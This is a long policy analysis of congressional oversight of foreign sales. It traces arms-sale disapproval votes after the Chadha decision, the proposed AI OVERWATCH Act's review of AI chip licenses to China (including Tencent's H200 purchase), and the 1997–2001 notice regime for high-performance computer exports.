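Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court by judging particular people. He was reluctant to condemn every legislative veto because of one unusual case. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that without the legislative veto, Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or give the executive branch broad powers with little control over their use. The Export Control Reform Act fits the second description fairly well.

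In February 1986 Congress amended the arms sales law so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. A president therefore needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to protect a sale.

*Chadha* removed a power that Congress had never successfully used. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 171 concurrent resolutions, only one of which received a floor vote in both chambers. It opposed President Reagan's 1981 sale of AWACS radar surveillance planes to Saudi Arabia. The House passed it 301 to 111, but the Senate rejected it 48 to 52. If three senators had switched sides, Congress would have blocked the sale without Reagan's agreement.

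### The votes since *Chadha*

| Date of first vote | Sale | Votes for and against blocking it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Aircraft and missiles for Jordan | Senate 97–1; House by voice | Became law, but only as a delay |
| May 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Senate 73–22; House 356–62 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 66–34 |
| May 1989 | Technology for Japan's FS-X fighter | Senate by voice; House 241–168 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 66–34 |
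| June 2019 | Bombs and related technology for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Senate 53–45 on two of three resolutions; House passed all three | Vetoed; Senate overrides failed |
| June 2025 | Drones for Qatar; helicopters for the United Arab Emirates | Senate 39–56 on each | Stayed in committee |
| July 2025 | Weapons for Israel | Senate 27–70 on the first of two resolutions | Rejected |
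| April 2026 | Bulldozers for Israel | Senate 40–59 | Stayed in committee |
| April 2026 | 1,000-pound bombs for Israel | Senate 36–63 | Stayed in committee |

Opponents of the 1986 Saudi sale came closest to a permanent ban. The sale was worth $354 million, according to Voteview's *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 472*, and included Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The House and Senate both voted to block the sale, which would have been enough to stop it under the procedure that *Chadha* ended. Reagan vetoed the resolution and promised to remove the Stingers. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him, and the rest of the sale went ahead. The Senate fell one vote short again in 1989, after President George H. W. Bush vetoed the resolution on the FS-X.

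Congress was much further from overriding the 2019 vetoes. In May of that year Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to complete 22 arms deals with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for Congress. The deals were worth more than $8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Arms Sales to the Middle East*. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and seven Republicans joined Democrats on the first two, as Defense Daily reported. The House passed three, which President Trump vetoed. No more than 46 senators then voted to override any veto.

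In 2025 and 2026, opponents of arms sales could not get even a Senate majority. Resolutions in June 2025 sought to block $1.9 billion of armed drones for Qatar and $1.6 billion of equipment for the United Arab Emirates, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *US Senate clears over $3b in arms sales to Qatar, UAE*. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, objected mainly to the two governments' dealings with Trump. Qatar had given Trump a luxury jet, and an Emirati-backed firm had used a cryptocurrency linked to him. Murphy compared these benefits to the tribute that kings once demanded (Congressional Record, 2025).

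Opposition to arming Israel grew faster. Twelve Democrats who had previously supported the sales voted to block one in July 2025, according to Politico's *Senate votes down Israel arms sales ban, despite growing Democrat support* (2025). By April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had won 40 votes to block a $295 million sale of bulldozers and 36 to block a $151.8 million sale of bombs, according to Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). But seven Democrats and every Republican who voted opposed the bulldozer resolution.

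One of those Democrats, Chris Coons, had voted the same day to end the war with Iran. He said his votes on Israel neither endorsed its government's actions nor abandoned the country, according to CP24's *US Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026). Republicans argued that blocking the weapons could hurt the American war effort. A senator may dislike a sale but still vote to allow it because blocking it could harm an ally. That reason would carry less weight for chip sales to China, which most members regard as a rival.

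Members of Congress rarely used the procedure against China, even when the United States sold it military equipment. In April 1986 they introduced three resolutions opposing the sale of aircraft electronics to China, and none reached a recorded floor vote.

### The one resolution that became law

On October 21, 1985, Reagan notified Congress of a sale of fighter aircraft, air defense missiles and other weapons to Jordan, worth up to $2 billion. Many members did not want to arm Jordan before it made peace with Israel. Republican leaders had warned Reagan that the sale would almost certainly fail. Bob Michel, the House Republican leader, saw "no possibility whatsoever" that the House would approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *73 Senators Ask Hedge on Jordan Arms*.

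The Senate voted 97 to 1 for a compromise resolution that barred any offer of the advanced weapons before March 1, 1986, unless "direct and meaningful" peace negotiations between Jordan and Israel were under way. In the House, about 275 members had signed a stronger resolution rejecting the sale, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate passes resolution by 97-1 vote to delay arms sale to Jordan*. That was about 15 short of the number needed to override a veto if every member voted. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Reagan signed it on November 25.

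The Congressional Research Service does not count the resolution as blocking a sale, because the ban was temporary and conditional. The distinction is fair, but the resolution did prevent Reagan from completing the sale that winter. In early February 1986, before the ban expired, the administration postponed the sale indefinitely. Opponents succeeded because they had enough votes to make a veto risky and the compromise let Reagan avoid an outright defeat.

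### Sales that Congress changed without a law

Presidents have often made concessions to avoid losing a vote. Reagan won the AWACS vote in 1981 after giving Congress written commitments about the planes. In 1985 Congress required him to certify that those commitments had been met before he delivered the planes. In 1986 he dropped 200 Stinger launchers and 600 reloads from the Saudi sale.

Pakistan lost a purchase of eight F-16s in 2016 even though the formal attempt to block it failed. The Obama administration had proposed the sale, and in March the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set aside a motion that would have forced a vote on a resolution against it. Members of Congress also objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer by the May deadline, so it expired.

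Congress could influence that sale because it controlled the aid money. It has no similar leverage over a Chinese internet company that pays Nvidia in full.

Informal pressure probably stops more sales than the public record shows. An administration that expects Congress to object may never propose the sale, and most discussions with committee leaders are confidential. That confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether lawmakers changed an administration's mind or only gave it another reason to drop a sale it already doubted.

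### Emergency waivers and ignored holds

The President can skip the review period by stating that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. He must send Congress a detailed justification, but the act does not define an emergency or require Congress to agree that one exists. Congress can still pass a law to block the sale, as it tried to in 2019, but the weapons may ship before it votes.

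Administrations of both parties have used this power. Under President Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken declared emergencies for arms sales to Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and for two sales to Israel in December 2023. Under President Trump, Secretary of State Marco Rubio did the same for sales to Israel in February 2025 and to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait in March 2026. Legis1 lists more waivers in May 2026, including one for Qatar, and argues that the administration has made the exception routine.

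The March and May waivers are easier to defend than the decision to rush bulldozers to Israel in February 2025. The United States was at war with Iran in March, and nearby countries' need for missile defense radars fit the ordinary meaning of an emergency. Both sales that Sanders challenged in April 2026 had gone through under emergency waivers, so senators were voting on deals that had never had a normal review period.

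The President can also avoid the review under the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets him waive the arms sales law for up to $750 million of cash sales a year, with no more than $500 million to any one country. He must first consult four committees, explain the policy in writing and determine that the sale is vital to American security.

An emergency declaration also overrides any informal hold. Before the 2019 declaration, Menendez, then the ranking member of Foreign Relations, had held up sales of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for about a year because of civilian deaths in Yemen. Pompeo's 22 deals included those bombs.

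The State Department can also ignore a hold without declaring an emergency. On February 7, 2025, it formally notified Congress of more than $7 billion in bombs and missiles for Israel while Meeks still had a hold on the sale. If he becomes chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2027, his holds will have no more legal force than they do now, but he will be able to schedule hearings on a sale and bring a resolution against it before the committee.

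## What would the AI OVERWATCH Act add to a chip license decision?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send two congressional committees a written justification for an AI chip sale to China 30 days before approving the license. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on December 18, 2025, ten days after President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. Mast modeled it on arms sales review. Congress could still block a sale only by passing a law, over a veto if necessary, so the bill's required certifications and bans would probably restrain BIS more than the threat of a vote. No version had become law by December 5, 2026, but congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put one in the annual defense bill.

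The bill has changed considerably since Mast introduced it. His committee amended it in January 2026, senators introduced their own version in April, and Mast offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the House defense bill.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Same review as the H200 | Banned | Banned |
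| Wait before BIS can license H200s | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Resolution to block a license | Yes, with a Senate fast track | None | Yes, but no fast track |
| Existing licenses for China | Ended | Ended | Ended |

### Which chips and buyers does it cover?

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), covers the AI chips that BIS already controls, close equivalents, and data center chips that exceed any of several technical limits. One of these limits, a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, would cover Nvidia's H20, which has a relatively slow processor but fast memory. The bill exempts chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those for gaming computers.

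The bill applies to sales to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Mast's later text drops Venezuela and lets the Secretary of State add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The bill also covers buyers whose parent company is in a listed country, so a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore would need a license. BIS could not issue a general license covering many sales at once.

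BIS would also lose some of its freedom to redefine which chips need review. It could not change the technical limits until 18 months after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. Mast's later text extends this to 24 months. Under either version, a change would also need a majority vote of the Operating Committee, where Defense, State and Energy sit with Commerce. In ordinary license disputes, the committee's Commerce chair decides alone.

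### What would BIS have to certify?

BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of the license application, including the number of chips, the end user and the license conditions. With it, BIS would send three certifications, the analysis behind them, and an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. The Director of National Intelligence could include a separate assessment.

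The certification on military use would be the hardest for BIS to give for Tencent. BIS would have to certify that the sale had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that Tencent had never supported, even indirectly, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and never would. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Mast's June text, also requires BIS to certify that the US government has no information indicating such support. But the Pentagon has listed Tencent as a Chinese military company since January 2025. An official who signed that certification would contradict the Pentagon, or at least have to explain why the listing did not indicate such support.

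BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers. The original bill requires enough chips and memory to meet "the entirety of the demand of United States persons". Under a literal reading, a single American company waiting for H200s could block every sale to China. Mast removed that phrase from the June text, which requires only that the license not harm the availability of chips and memory.

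The remaining certification in the original bill concerns America's lead over China in total computing power. Every H200 that Tencent installed would narrow that lead slightly, unless Tencent would otherwise have bought equivalent chips from Huawei. BIS could argue that 75,000 chips were too few to matter, since American companies had been on course to deploy more than 14 million advanced chips in 2025. But it could make the same argument about the next 75,000, and the bill does not require it to add up the sales.

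Nobody outside the executive branch would have to approve these certifications. Because the bill amends the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), that law's exemption from ordinary court review would presumably cover them. A committee that thought a certification was false could question the officials responsible or try to pass a law, but it would at least have seen their reasons before the sale.

### Tencent's 150,000 chips, day by day

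BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips for Tencent. These sales needed separate licenses, so under the Act BIS would have had to send Congress at least two packages, and opponents would probably have needed at least two resolutions to stop all 150,000 chips.

If the original bill became law today, both licenses would end immediately. It makes no exception for chips that Tencent has already ordered or paid for. It might also affect some of the roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong, because it covers transfers within China as well as exports from the United States.

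BIS would then have to deny new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress its chip strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could keep the pause in place by never submitting it, though one that wanted to sell chips would have a reason to finish it quickly. Under the June text, BIS would have to deny applications within one business day during the pause, so Nvidia would have to reapply afterward.

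Suppose the pause is over and BIS proposes to license the 75,000 Nvidia chips. The schedule below follows the original bill and assumes that opponents in Congress move quickly while the Senate committee and the President use all the time they have.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The two committees receive BIS's package |
| 1 | A senator introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the sale |
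| 11 | If the Senate committee has not acted, a supporter moves to discharge the resolution |
| 12 | The Senate passes it by a simple majority |
| 16 | The House passes it, after Foreign Affairs has reported it, and Congress sends it to the President |
| 28 | The President vetoes it on the last possible day |
| 29 | Both chambers vote on whether to override the veto |
| 30 | If the override fails, BIS may issue the license |

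The House would have about four days to act because the Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a measure. On day 29, 34 senators could allow the sale to go ahead by voting against overriding the President's veto.

If Congress overrode the veto on day 35, the resolution would still become law and prohibit the sale. But BIS could have issued the license on day 30, and Nvidia could already have started shipping.

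Under the June text, a joint resolution would probably stall in Congress before the president could veto it. Mast kept the joint resolution but removed the Senate fast track, so the committee could simply never vote on it, and opponents on the floor could filibuster it, which usually takes 60 votes to overcome. The text also extends the wait to 60 days for packages that arrive between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is often away, but it leaves the deadline for a resolution at 30 days, possibly because of a drafting mistake.

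The June text allows a resolution to name the buyer and give the type and number of chips, but no other licensing information. Senators could then debate publicly whether Tencent should get 75,000 H200s without publishing the rest of Nvidia's application.

### The ban on Blackwell chips

BIS already denies licenses for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by default, but it can make exceptions, and the administration can change the rule. At its January meeting, the House Foreign Affairs Committee added a two-year ban to the bill as part of a bipartisan agreement, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*.

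Mast's June text would require BIS to deny every license for a chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling as in BIS's January rule. The ban has no end date. BIS could not change the threshold until 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy, and it would first have to update the strategy, consult the committees and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee.

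The June ban also covers slower chips with a processing performance of at least 4,800 if companies first marketed them after January 1, 2026. Nvidia designed both the H800 and the H20 to fall outside American limits, and this provision would make it much harder to do that again. BIS could still license the H200, but it would have to refuse a new chip of the same speed.

### Who are the trusted buyers?

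The bill's exemption for a "trusted United States person" is meant for American companies operating in countries the bill does not treat as adversaries, so Tencent could not qualify. An American cloud provider that BIS had designated as trusted could, for example, ship H200s to its own data center in Malaysia without the usual license, provided it kept ownership and control of the chips.

A trusted company would have to meet security standards, including controls on remote access, and undergo annual audits or attest to its compliance. It could not place most of its computing power outside the United States, and investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10 percent of the company. The June text would also require it to check customers' identities.

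The exemption makes the bill more attractive to companies that export to friendly countries. But it would reduce what committees can see, because exempt companies wouldn't file license applications. Lawmakers worried about Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia would have to ask for the audits instead.

### How closely does it follow arms sales review?

The original bill copied the 30-day wait, the joint resolution and the Senate's fast-track procedure from arms sales law. It also kept that law's weakness in the House, where a resolution gets priority only after the committee reports it.

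The AI OVERWATCH Act is stricter than arms sales law in several ways. Congress reviews most weapons sales only above a certain value, but a license to export a single data center chip to China would trigger review under the bill. The President can skip review of an arms sale by declaring an emergency, but the bill has no emergency waiver, and it would ban some chip sales outright.

The public would, however, learn less about chip licenses than about government arms sales, for which notices must be mostly unclassified. The chip bill does not require BIS to publish anything, so ECRA's secrecy rule would still cover Nvidia's application, and a committee would have to vote to release confidential details. The bill also creates no equivalent of the informal holds that committee leaders place on arms sales, though BIS might start consulting those leaders early to avoid fights after formal notice.

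### The January hearing and committee vote

Mast defended the comparison with arms sales at a hearing on January 14, 2026, the day after BIS released its H200 rule. He said his committee already reviewed sales of fighter jets, engines and missiles, and should also review sales of chips that could strengthen a foreign military. He conceded that "not every chip sale is a military sale" but said many are, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms* (2026).

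The committee approved the bill a week later by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted against it, and fellow Republican Darrell Issa voted present. All seven original sponsors were Republicans, but the vote showed that Democrats also supported the idea. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) quoted Mast as saying that Nvidia and other companies wanted to sell "millions of advanced AI chips" to Chinese military companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The public could not check that claim until November, when Mast released figures showing requests for 3.4 million chips for all Chinese buyers.

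Before the vote, supporters of Trump campaigned against the bill, arguing that it undermined his authority. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and the activist Laura Loomer both opposed it. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, complained that "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" had spread lies about it, Axios reported. He argued that the bill carried out Trump's own plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet answering the criticisms.

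The opposition had little effect on the committee vote but may have mattered more to House leaders, who decide which bills reach the floor. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had not taken a position when the committee voted.

### The Senate versions and the defense bill

On April 30, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced a companion bill with two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has nearly the same definitions, certifications and Blackwell ban as Mast's June text, but it has no procedure for blocking a license. BIS could issue the license once 30 days had passed. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale, as it can now.

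Banks had earlier proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips but would not have let Congress review each license. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), BIS included the bill's main principles in its January H200 rule.

In July, senators added another version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to a package of changes to their fiscal year 2027 defense bill. This version shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*Tech*, 2026). The administration had not publicly taken a position on the bill by then, despite Sacks's earlier criticism.

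The July version also changed the certifications in a way that could decide whether Tencent gets its chips. Banks's summary says Commerce would have to certify that a sale would not hurt American supply, divert manufacturing capacity, violate "existing end user or use controls", or give unauthorized parties remote access. BIS approved the Tencent sales under its existing controls, so it could presumably certify them again. Under Mast's June text, the Pentagon's listing of Tencent would make certification much harder. Supporters describe the bill as putting the H200 rule into law, which would make it harder for a later president to relax. But Congress would also be accepting that BIS may license H200s for China.

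*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies had lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged lawmakers in November to leave the provisions out of the NDAA for the sake of the American chip industry. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the bills for the first time on December 3, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

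Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include AI OVERWATCH in the combined defense bill, which they expected to release within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and Trump would have to sign it.

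As of December 5, the defense bill appeared likely to include some form of review. Faisal describes it as a 30-day window in which Congress could block licenses for chips below the Blackwell level, but it is less clear how Congress would do so. Banks's April bill had no disapproval resolution, and his July summary does not mention one. If the negotiators followed his approach, lawmakers would have time to object but no special way to force a vote. It is also unclear whether the final text would end existing licenses.

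### Are chips enough like weapons?

Supporters argue that an AI chip can strengthen an army even if a commercial company buys it. Mast said in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *JUST IN* (2026) that computing power entering China for civilian use "is the same compute that goes into China for military use". This is a reasonable concern because China has a policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, and an H200 can run a targeting system as well as a shopping service. But the argument proves less about any particular sale, because even if most of Tencent's computing work were civilian, officials would still need evidence to tell whether any of it was military.

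Chips also sell in much larger quantities than weapons, and they lose value when a faster model appears. Nvidia sells them by the tens of thousands, while a government may order a few dozen fighter jets and wait years for delivery. Opponents can argue that an extra month would put American exporters at a disadvantage and that committees would struggle to review so many deals.

Both problems look manageable based on the available numbers. BIS approved 21 applications for H200-class chips between December 2025 and May 2026. At that rate, committees would receive about 50 packages a year and have about four under review at once. Nvidia said review and licensing of its H200 sales had taken more than six months, so a 30-day wait would also be short by comparison. The open-ended pause for the strategy could delay companies far longer.

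A harder objection, made by Sacks and Jensen Huang, is that sales may serve American interests by keeping China dependent on American chips. The bill at least requires the government's strategy to assess whether China would reduce its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips. The original bill assigns that assessment to the Director of National Intelligence, while the June text assigns it to the Commerce Secretary, working with the director and other officials. Critics could more easily dismiss an assessment by the department that issues the licenses.

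### Accountability and the President's freedom to bargain

Presidents use export controls in negotiations, as Bessent said the administration had done with the H20 in 2025. If AI OVERWATCH had been law then, Trump could have promised to allow H20 sales, but BIS could not have issued a license until it made its certifications and waited 30 days. Trump could not have offered Blackwell chips while the ban lasted.

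Critics see this as a loss of flexibility that could make a trade deal harder to reach. China objected when senators moved to add the bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters see the loss as a benefit. They don't think a president should trade away a security restriction for a commercial concession, and they want officials to explain a sale before it happens.

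Some supporters also say that the bill doesn't limit Trump because it follows his policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favors tighter controls, wrote that the bill would "codify" his prohibition on selling the most capable chips to adversaries. That is true of Blackwell under the policy in December 2026. But a law would also stop him from changing that policy, as he did for the H200 a year earlier. Davidson's claim that the bill carries out Trump's plan and Loomer's complaint that it limits Trump can therefore both be right.

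### Would notice alone change a decision?

When Congress has no realistic chance of overriding a veto, the main practical difference between the House and Senate bills is whether opponents can force members to vote. A senator who has to vote on selling 75,000 chips to a company on the Pentagon's list may press the administration to reduce the number or add conditions. Presidents have changed arms sales to avoid losing similar votes. Mast's June text removes much of that pressure by dropping the fast track, and Banks's April bill has neither the fast track nor the resolution.

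A month's notice would have helped Meeks and Warren, who received information about the first H200 approval only after BIS had granted it. They could have questioned Kessler before BIS decided, or asked their committees to vote to release the details, though a release would have needed Republican votes.

In December 2025, Warren and Senator Andy Kim sent Lutnick their objections five days before Trump announced the H200 sales, but the administration went ahead. Under the Act, an administration that has already decided to sell, and expects its party to block a veto override, can still issue the license on day 30 despite the committees' objections.

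The certifications could have more effect because BIS would have to prepare them before Congress was involved. If Kessler could not explain why Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list did not matter, he might reject the application instead of sending the committees a weak case. Their effect would depend on the final wording. Certifying that Tencent complies with BIS's existing rules would only require BIS to repeat a judgment it had already made, while Mast's June text would require it to account for what the whole government knows about the company.

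## How did Congress supervise computer exports to China after 1997?

In November 1997 Congress required exporters to give the government ten days' notice before selling fast computers to China and 49 other countries. The law combined a notice period with a fixed limit on computing power, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would. To raise the speed at which the requirement began, the President had to report to Congress and wait six months. The notices stopped some doubtful sales, but the wait did not stop any of the increases that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush announced. By late March 2001 the notice requirement no longer covered any computers.

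### The computers that reached weapons institutes

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed its controls on high-performance computers. It rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers by risk. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were all in Tier 3. A company could sell a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in these countries without a license, but it had to determine for itself whether the buyer was civilian. Sales to military buyers required a license above 2,000 MTOPS, and all sales required one above 7,000.

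*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes two cases that showed the weakness of that arrangement. Russia reportedly evaded the license rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer, without a license, to a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States in November.

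Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, wrote an amendment with Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat. It would have required the government's written approval for sales of computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more to countries of concern, as Diamond explained in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. The Senate voted 72 to 27 in July 1997 for a GAO study instead, Grams (1997) recalled in *DOD Authorization Bill Conference Report*. The final defense authorization act included the study and a milder version of the amendment, which let a sale go ahead unless an agency objected. Clinton signed the act on November 18, despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

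### What sections 1211 to 1215 required

If Sun wanted to sell a 3,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese telephone company in 1998, section 1211 required it to notify Commerce, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, Sun had to apply for a license; otherwise it could ship the computer.

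Congress gave itself a role only when the President wanted to raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit. He had to report to four committees (Senate Banking, the committee now called House Foreign Affairs, and the armed services committees of both chambers) and wait 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. The President could also take any country except China or Russia off the list after 120 days' notice.

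Section 1213 required Commerce to check every computer above the limit after it arrived and to send the four committees named in section 1215 a yearly list of the computers, their buyers and the results of the checks. Section 1212 called for a single report on earlier exports, and section 1214 ordered the GAO study.

Unlike the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act, the law did not let committees review individual sales in advance. It also created no special procedure for blocking a higher limit. The wait applied only to the notice limit, so the President could immediately raise the other limit, above which every sale needed a license.

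### Which sales did the notices stop?

In September 1999 GAO published figures for the first 13 months of the procedure, from February 1998 to March 1999.

| | All countries | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 938 | 503 |
| Allowed without a license | 828 | 442 |
| Incomplete | 9 | 2 |
| License required after an objection | 101 | 59 |
| – License approved | 16 | 9 |
| – License denied | 6 | 3 |
| – Application returned without a decision | 79 | 47 |

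Returning an application blocked the sale, at least temporarily. Returns and denials together stopped about 9 percent of the proposed exports. Some of the buyers still got a computer, because exporters sometimes substituted one rated below 2,000 MTOPS.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 of the objections and Defense 55, with some overlap, while Commerce raised three and Energy none. Commerce pointed out that an agency often stayed silent once another had objected, but the gap still suggests that Commerce alone would have allowed more of these sales. Twenty-nine of the arms control agency's objections concerned Chinese telecommunications buyers that its officials believed had close ties to the military. The agency became part of the State Department in the spring of 1999, so exporters faced one fewer independent reviewer.

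At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, cited among other examples a $348,000 computer that Digital Equipment Corporation had wanted to sell to the Harbin Institute of Technology. He said the institute made parts for Chinese long-range missiles. The Commerce Department denied the license after two agencies objected.

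GAO also found nine proposed sales to buyers who had received fast computers without a license before the law took effect. Commerce replied that these were only 2.6 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. But the exporters had judged all these buyers to be civilian, and the agencies had information the exporters lacked.

### Checks after shipment

In the law's first year, companies exported 390 computers above the limit to Tier 3 countries, including 191 to China. The Commerce Department made visits to check 104 of the 390, but only one of those was in China. China refused all such visits until June 1998, by which time 105 of the 191 computers had already shipped. It then agreed to allow visits under certain conditions, but exporters shipped another 82 computers there without the Chinese government certificate required for a visit. Commerce did not make exporters obtain the certificate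 until early 1999.

The next year was somewhat better. Exports rose to nearly 700 computers, of which 473 went to China, and officials made more than 240 checks, including 46 in China, according to *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) by the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. Officials mostly visited banks, insurers, railroads and telephone companies, and often returned to the same buyer because the law required them to check each computer. William Reinsch, who ran the bureau, said that checking everything was impossible and let a foreign government "pick and choose which computers it permits us to see".

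Staff shortages don't explain the results in China, though his complaint about wasted visits was reasonable. Commerce had checked about half of the computers outside China in the first year, and GAO noted that the department could not name any other checks it had given up to make time for these. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700, and a Commerce official testified that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

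### Why the limit kept rising

Presidents raised the notice limit four times in 14 months, and raised the license limit along with it.

| Announced | Notice required above (MTOPS) | Notice limit took effect | License required above, for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | 2,000 | February 1998 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 | 20,000 |
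| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Notices had ended | – | 190,000 |

By 1999, ordinary computers were fast enough to fall under the law. Dan Hoydysh, who represented computer companies at that year's hearing, said that processors had gone from about 500 to 1,700 MTOPS in a year, and that Apple was already selling a personal computer rated at about 2,700. He said that the six-month wait was longer than the life of many products, and that some companies had removed features to keep computers below the limit. He suggested a 30-day wait, the period Congress allowed itself for arms sales.

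Milhollin answered that the burden was tiny. Companies were sending three or four notices a day, and each required a form and a ten-day wait. He added that the industry had predicted in 1995 that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, and that they still weren't in 1999. In 1998, the GAO study required by section 1214 had found no American company that had lost a sale in a Tier 3 country to a foreign competitor. But personal computers had not yet reached the limit then, and Hoydysh expected foreign companies to sell more than a million comparable machines in 2000.

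In October 2000 Congress shortened the waiting period for future reports to 60 days. Clinton had already reported the increase to 28,000 MTOPS, so that increase still had to wait six months. It took effect on February 26, 2001, and the limit of 85,000 MTOPS replaced it 22 days later, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

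### Clusters of ordinary computers

A buyer could also avoid the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. In December 2000 GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license limit at the time. A research center in India, a Tier 3 country, had built one. A House committee formed in 1998 over satellite exports had also found that Chinese users were linking slower machines.

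The law applied to one computer at a time, so a buyer could legally import a hundred machines that each fell below the limit. Lowering the limit would not have prevented this unless Congress was willing to control ordinary personal computers.

Clusters were not a perfect substitute for a large computer. Officials at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software its operators had to schedule work and move data by hand. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon export control official, told the House committee that high-performance computers connected their processors to memory much more tightly than desktops did. He thought controlling desktops was pointless but high-performance computers were still worth controlling.

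MTOPS could not separate the two kinds well because the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between processors and memory. Two computers with the same rating could therefore differ considerably in the work they did.

### What did GAO think of the President's reports?

GAO found fault with the justification for every increase announced between July 1999 and January 2002, and all of them took effect.

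GAO found in November 1999 that the first report left out the required assessment of how foreign military use would affect American security. The report instead discussed the importance of a strong American computer industry. Commerce and Defense argued that this was the main security issue because the armed forces depended on the industry's products. GAO replied that Congress had asked a different question.

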